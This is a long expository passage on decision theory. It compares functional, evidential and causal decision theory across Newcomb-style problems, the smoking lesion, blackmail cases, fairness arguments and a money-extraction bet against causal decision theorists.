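Some impossible suppositions also remain, because the agent still has to consider what would happen if her procedure returned an output that it doesn't return. Pragmatic FDT fixes in advance how she represents her procedure and what counts as a match, which keeps her from reasoning far enough to reach a contradiction. This should work for most predictors, but it would fail against one that rewarded her for choosing what her procedure ranks second.

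### What if someone changed the source code?

Another defender of FDT proposes that a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it uses a correlation that would hold whatever source code a designer chose for the agent. If the designer gave a Scot code that takes both boxes, the passport reader would still predict one box, so its prediction would no longer match her choice. A simulator that examined the new code would predict two boxes, which would still match.

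This replaces an impossible supposition with a change someone could make, at least to a computer program. It allows for degrees of dependence and doesn't require the predictor to represent the agent. A predictor that has only watched her play earlier rounds can qualify, because different code would have led her to play those rounds differently. The designer must choose the code before the predictor gathers its evidence, or even the simulator would fail the test.

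The definition needs a further restriction. Suppose a predictor fills the box for any program written in Python and predicts that all such programs will take one box. A designer who knew this would use Python. But whether the box is filled depends on the programming language, not on what the program returns. A Python program that takes both boxes gets an extra $1,000.

A more extreme predictor could reward only agents who choose by taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, and punish agents who reach the same choice by another method. A designer should then build an agent that alphabetizes its options. Another defender of FDT objects to the source-code definition for this reason. FDT ranks the outputs of the procedure an agent already has, so its defenders can agree that an alphabetizing procedure would be more useful here without calling that procedure rational.

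The designer could avoid this problem by comparing only programs that differ in what they return. But she would then have to decide whether to change the output for a single input or for similar inputs too, which was Schwarz's question about how far a supposition should spread. She can at least specify the change and run the experiment.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a more serious difficulty. If a designer installs new code in one twin before they play, the other twin's behavior won't change, so the correlation breaks and the definition implies that neither depends on the other. To get FDT's recommendation to cooperate, the designer would have to change the code in both twins at once. She would need to know which other agents count as running the same procedure, which the definition doesn't specify.

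## Should the predictor's method matter at all?

FDT's advice changes with the predictor's method, so its supporters need an account of dependence. Supporters of EDT and CDT mostly don't need one. A player needs to know only how strongly her choice is correlated with the money, given everything else she knows, if she follows EDT, or whether her choice causes the money to be there, if she follows CDT.

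The method can still affect EDT's advice indirectly, because it determines how much a player can learn about the prediction by examining herself.

### What introspection does to a correlation

In the 1980s Ellery Eells defended EDT with the "tickle defence". He argued that a trait such as the smoking lesion can influence a rational choice only by changing what the agent wants or believes. If she notices the change, perhaps as a craving or "tickle", she already has the evidence about the trait that her choice would have given her.

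Some invented figures for 2,000 people show how this works:

| | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel a craving | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| People who don't | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Everyone | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

Smokers as a whole are far more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion, but someone who feels the craving has a 90% chance of having it whether or not she smokes. EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT and FDT do.

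Eells assumed that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once you know whether the cause is present. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (2022, first published in 1986), Eells and Sober defend EDT without that assumption.

The defence can also apply to the passport reader. Suppose a player doesn't know that the predictor uses nationality but feels drawn to the single box, as most Scots do. If nationality affects people's choices only through this feeling, among those who have it, one-boxers are no more likely to be Scots than two-boxers. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, and so does FDT.

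Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices*, however, that the defence fails if the predictor considers both the player's inclination and whether she will follow it, as a simulation of her whole deliberation does. If she feels drawn to one box and then overrules the feeling, the simulated player probably does the same. Her choice is still evidence about the money, so EDT recommends one box, again in agreement with FDT.

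Introspection can therefore bring EDT close to FDT without any theory of dependence, but the two can still disagree. If a gene affects her choice in some way she can't feel, EDT recommends one box where FDT recommends both. Conversely, suppose that thinking about Newcomb's problem last week left her inclined to take one box, and she knows that the predictor read this inclination. Her choice today gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends both boxes. FDT recommends one, provided that a different answer from her decision procedure would have left her with a different inclination.

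Yudkowsky and Soares note that introspection doesn't help in XOR blackmail either. However well the agent knows her own wishes, paying would still prove that her house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying.

### Choices as interventions

Followers of CDT can accept that a correlation survives introspection, but they then need a reason to ignore it. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed one that keeps EDT's rule for valuing options.

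Their proposal relies on interventions, which cause an act independently of its usual causes. Suppose people who take a certain supplement get ill less often, but only because health-conscious people take it and also exercise. Taking it by choice is evidence of good health. If an experimenter pays randomly chosen people to take it, the correlation disappears, because the payment is unrelated to exercise.

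Meek and Glymour treat a decision as an intervention of this kind. Taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full, but intervening to take one box is not. If the player thinks the box has a probability *m* of being full, intervening to take one box is worth *m* × $1,000,000, and intervening to take both is worth $1,000 more. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers agree that she should choose the option with the best expected payoff, but they disagree about what a choice is.

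A reliable predictor is itself evidence that players rarely intervene, which weakens this argument for two-boxing. If the predictor does no better than a coin toss when players intervene, it can be right 99% of the time only if at most 2% of choices are interventions. Stern describes the possible reply that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, so the player should ignore the possibility that she isn't making one. But she would then be basing her decision on a possibility that she considers at most 2% likely.

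*Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* objects that there may be no interventions. Perhaps earlier causes fully determine the player's choice, and the predictor is sometimes wrong only because it can't observe them all. She still has a decision to make, as a robot running a fixed program would. If random electrical activity in her muscles occasionally made her take one box, that activity would count as an intervention in the technical sense, even though she has no control over it.

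Even a genuine intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* gives the example of two meteorologists who each estimate the chance of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai. The first puts both at 80%, the second puts both at 40%, and you know only that one of them is right about both. Rain in New Orleans doesn't affect the air in Shanghai, but it is a reason to trust the first meteorologist more. If you started out trusting them equally, seeing the rain should raise your probability of bad air from 60% to 67%. In the same way, a player who is unsure how common one-boxing and full boxes are could treat her own intervention as evidence about both.

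Stern would solve this by counting a choice as genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that she will choose each option. If she already knows about some later effect of her choice, every option must also have the same chance. People often lean strongly toward one option before they choose, so this stricter condition rules out many ordinary decisions. Stern accepts that a reader who finds these conditions too demanding could treat them as an argument against CDT.

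*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* instead recommends returning to the older version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed. In that version, the player assigns the same probability to the box being full whichever act she considers, so she takes both boxes. This avoids any claim about free choice, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to hold that probability fixed.

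### Sorting problems by their causes

Some philosophers think the source of the correlation matters for reasons unrelated to algorithms. In *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems*, Talbott (1987) distinguishes a predictor who genuinely predicts the agent's decision from one who makes her predictions come true by interfering with the decision. Talbott argues that cases where a gene influences the choice are equivalent to cases of interference, and that evidential and causal theories, properly qualified, disagree only about genuine prediction. If so, the smoking lesion can't be used to show that EDT gives bad advice.

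This is plausible for a gene that overrides an agent's deliberation, much as Mackie's hypnotist does. It is less plausible for a gene that gives her a mild taste for smoking but leaves the decision to her, or for a nationality that makes people slightly more inclined to take one box.

Another approach is to draw the causes in order and ask where each theory imagines making a change. Suppose a gene shapes the player's disposition and her disposition produces her act. The best choice then depends on what the predictor reads and on what she imagines changing:

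| What the predictor reads | Change only the act | Change the disposition | Change the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her gene | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Her disposition | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Her act, seen through a window on the future | One box | One box | One box |

One-boxing is better whenever the imagined change affects what the predictor reads. Followers of CDT use the first column of advice, and people who evaluate dispositions use the second. Followers of FDT usually choose as the second column advises, but they also imagine changing the same procedure wherever else it runs, so they cooperate with a distant twin. Nobody recommends choosing as though one could pick one's genes, although followers of EDT sometimes end up doing so.

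The table helps explain why the dispute over Newcomb's problem persists. People who agree about every causal fact may still disagree because they imagine changing different things. One could even hold that each column describes a different kind of rationality, and that no further fact settles which one the player should follow when they conflict.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes that what matters is whether facts outside the agent's influence determine what she does. The argument starts from a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, which involves no predictor. An agent is certain that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature settle everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether they had already settled that she would keep it down:

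| | Settled that she keeps it down | Not settled that she keeps it down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Standard CDT recommends that she raise her arm, because she can't affect yesterday's state of the universe or the laws of nature, and raising it pays $9 more in each column. But if she raises it, the past state and the laws can't have determined that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1, whereas she is certain to win $1 if she keeps it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down.

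Under Kment's theory, an agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts she can't influence determine her act, follow CDT on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by how probable she thinks each assumption is. Let *d* be her probability that such facts determine her act. If she expects the predictor to be 99% accurate either way, she should one-box when

*d* × $979,000 > (1 − *d*) × $1,000,

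or when *d* is above about 0.1%. On this view, learning the predictor's method is useful mainly as evidence about whether her choice was already determined. An accurate gene reader could provide that evidence as well as a simulator could.

### Which problems are fair?

FDT's supporters also make a more practical argument, that people who follow it do better. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They need the restriction because a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to whether the player will take one box, not to why.

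That description fits the simulator but not the passport reader. A Scottish and an English player may both take one box and be disposed to do so in any circumstances, yet the Scottish player gets $1,000,000 and the English player gets nothing because their passports differ. This version of the problem therefore isn't fair, so the claim that FDT does best in fair problems doesn't apply to it. A player who knows only the predictor's 99% record can't tell whether the claim applies to her situation.

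FDT advises players to take both boxes against the passport reader, and doing so pays $1,000 more for a player of either nationality. But CDT gives the same advice, so the results are no reason to prefer FDT.

The method matters in the same way in mechanical blackmail, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, the agent can stop it only by paying $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of EDT and CDT pay once the program is running, which makes them good targets. Followers of FDT refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts well leaves them alone. If the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average, which is less than $1,000 when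 *e* is below 0.1%.

Now suppose that the blackmailer has noticed only that the English usually pay, and targets every English person she can find, so refusing no longer prevents the threat. If the chance of being blackmailed is *r* regardless of the agent's policy, a policy of paying costs *r* × $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs *r* × $1,000,000. An English follower of FDT who knows this should pay, and does no better than anyone else.

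Fairness is also hard to define precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but the FDT agent is always punished and followers of other theories may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fair comparison would test each agent against a copy of itself, but they don't know how to turn that into a general rule.

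*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that claiming success in a class of problems nobody can define is a weak argument. MacAskill adds that the rival theories disagree about which choices have the highest expected utility, so using the classic cases to decide which theory earns the most requires assuming an answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill replies that this depends on what you know about her world. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, you would be glad to hear that she follows EDT, because that suggests she doesn't have the gene. If you knew she didn't have the gene, you would prefer her to follow CDT and enjoy smoking. This shows that a parent's hopes can be a poor guide to good decisions, but FDT's supporters can reply that they never wanted to count this kind of good news in a theory's favor.

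### Testing a decision theory by experiment

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) makes the argument from results more precise by comparing decision theory with a drug trial. An experimenter varies one factor, holds fixed whatever that factor doesn't influence, and measures the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, she could vary either the player's act or their decision theory. If she varies the act after the prediction, two-boxers get $1,000 more. If she varies the theory early enough to affect the prediction, people with a one-boxing theory usually get $1,000,000 and people with a two-boxing theory usually get $1,000.

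Greene favours varying the theory. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be strange for the more rational ones to do worse because of their rationality. A causal decision theorist can answer that they do worse because a predictor offered them less money, and that each still chose the best option she was offered.

The experiments are imaginary, so Greene has to stipulate the conditions that determine their outcomes. She assumes that the agent's probabilities match the real chances, that the agent can calculate without limit, and that nobody rewards or punishes the agent simply for holding a particular theory. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent believes that neither her act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. Changing either one would leave her risk of cancer the same, so she should smoke.

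Greene defines a reliable predictor as one with a high chance of predicting one-boxing when the player one-boxes, and two-boxing when she two-boxes. The passport reader satisfies this definition as long as people choose in the usual way for their country. But its predictions don't depend on decision theories that an experimenter assigns at random, so players given a two-boxing theory would earn $1,000 more on average than players given a one-boxing theory. Reliability in Greene's sense is therefore not enough to make the one-boxing theory succeed.

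Greene says the smoking case would be a classic Newcomb problem, not a medical one, if the agent's decision theory affected the lesion. By that standard, the passport reader's game is a medical problem, even though it has boxes and a predictor. Greene's argument therefore supports one-boxing only when the prediction responds to the player's decision theory.

The timing of the prediction also matters more to Greene than to supporters of FDT. If a predictor simulated the player before she was born, her later adoption of a decision theory couldn't have caused the prediction. Greene says an experiment on this case would test whatever process produced the player, not the rationality of her decisions. Under FDT, she should still take one box, because the simulation ran her decision procedure.

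Greene finds that earlier theories that aim at success also have trouble with timing. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent sticks to a plan she has actually made. If she first hears about the boxes after the prediction, she has no plan to stick to and takes both. Under the causal version of Meacham's theory, an agent does what she would have chosen to bind herself to, given her initial beliefs. If the prediction happened at noon on 1 July 2017, her choice depends on the probability she would assign, with no evidence at all, to living before that moment. She should take both boxes if that probability is below about 0.1%, but it is hard to see how she could find the right figure. Greene suggests that FDT may avoid this difficulty because it doesn't rely on time, though its followers must instead work out what depends on their decision procedure.

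MacAskill's proposal to judge acts and dispositions separately by their effects, which he calls global CDT, can accommodate both experiments. Against a simulator that hasn't yet made its prediction, a player should want to be disposed to take one box. Against the passport reader, she should want to be disposed to take both. Once either prediction has been made, taking both boxes is the right act, so the predictor's method matters only to which disposition she should want.

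This describes each stage clearly, and it explains why people admire one-boxers without requiring anyone to leave money behind. But a player who has acquired the best disposition will perform what MacAskill regards as the wrong act. He accepts this and says that an irrational act can come from a rational disposition. Greene would reply that if the theory that leads people to this act makes them richer, we should ask why we call the act wrong.

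### Buying a box from someone who predicts you

Many causal decision theorists dismiss the objection that one-boxers end up richer, because the player in Newcomb's problem never chooses to lose anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, designed the bet described earlier to answer this reply. A follower of CDT pays $1 for one of two boxes, knowing that the seller put $3 only in boxes she predicted he wouldn't buy and that her predictions are right 75% of the time. He loses 25 cents on average, though he could have lost nothing by declining.

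They then turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, at an expected loss of 25 cents, so CDT recommends paying to cancel. He is now certain to lose 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The calculation does not specify how the seller makes her predictions. It requires that the buyer's choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, and that he can't randomize in a way she can't foresee. She can still profit if she is right 55% of the time instead of 75%, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT still values one of them at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average.

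Crude methods can achieve this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's past moves. By October 2020, it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller could use similar statistics without simulating anyone.

A causal decision theorist might toss a coin to become unpredictable. If the seller had filled only one box and couldn't foresee the toss, he would make 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing the coin, because he thinks choosing the better-looking box is at least as good. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him reach for a coin.

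Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways of changing CDT. If the buyer follows the plan that looked best on Monday, he avoids paying to cancel, but he still loses money when Tuesday's offer is the only one. If he considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its worst case, he declines to buy because either box might well be empty. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so someone can avoid this loss without becoming a one-boxer or knowing anything about the predictor's method.

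Under EDT, the buyer should walk away, since buying either box is evidence that it is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the same to hold under FDT. It does if the seller's prediction tracks the buyer's decision procedure. But suppose she knows only that left-handed people tend to buy the left box and right-handed people the right one, and the buyer doesn't know her method. Under FDT, he should then treat the contents as independent of his decision, as he would under CDT. He will value one of the boxes at $1.50 or more and buy it. If his handedness still influences which one he picks, he loses the same 25 cents on average.

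Uncertainty about the method makes this worse for FDT. Let *q* again be the probability that the prediction tracks the buyer's procedure. The better-looking box is worth 75 cents to him if it does and at least $1.50 if it doesn't, so his expected profit from buying it is at least

*q* × $0.75 + (1 − *q*) × $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 − *q* × $0.75.

He therefore buys whenever *q* is below two thirds, even if he thinks tracking more likely than not. In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, by contrast, a 1% chance of tracking is enough to make a follower of FDT take one box and probably leave rich.
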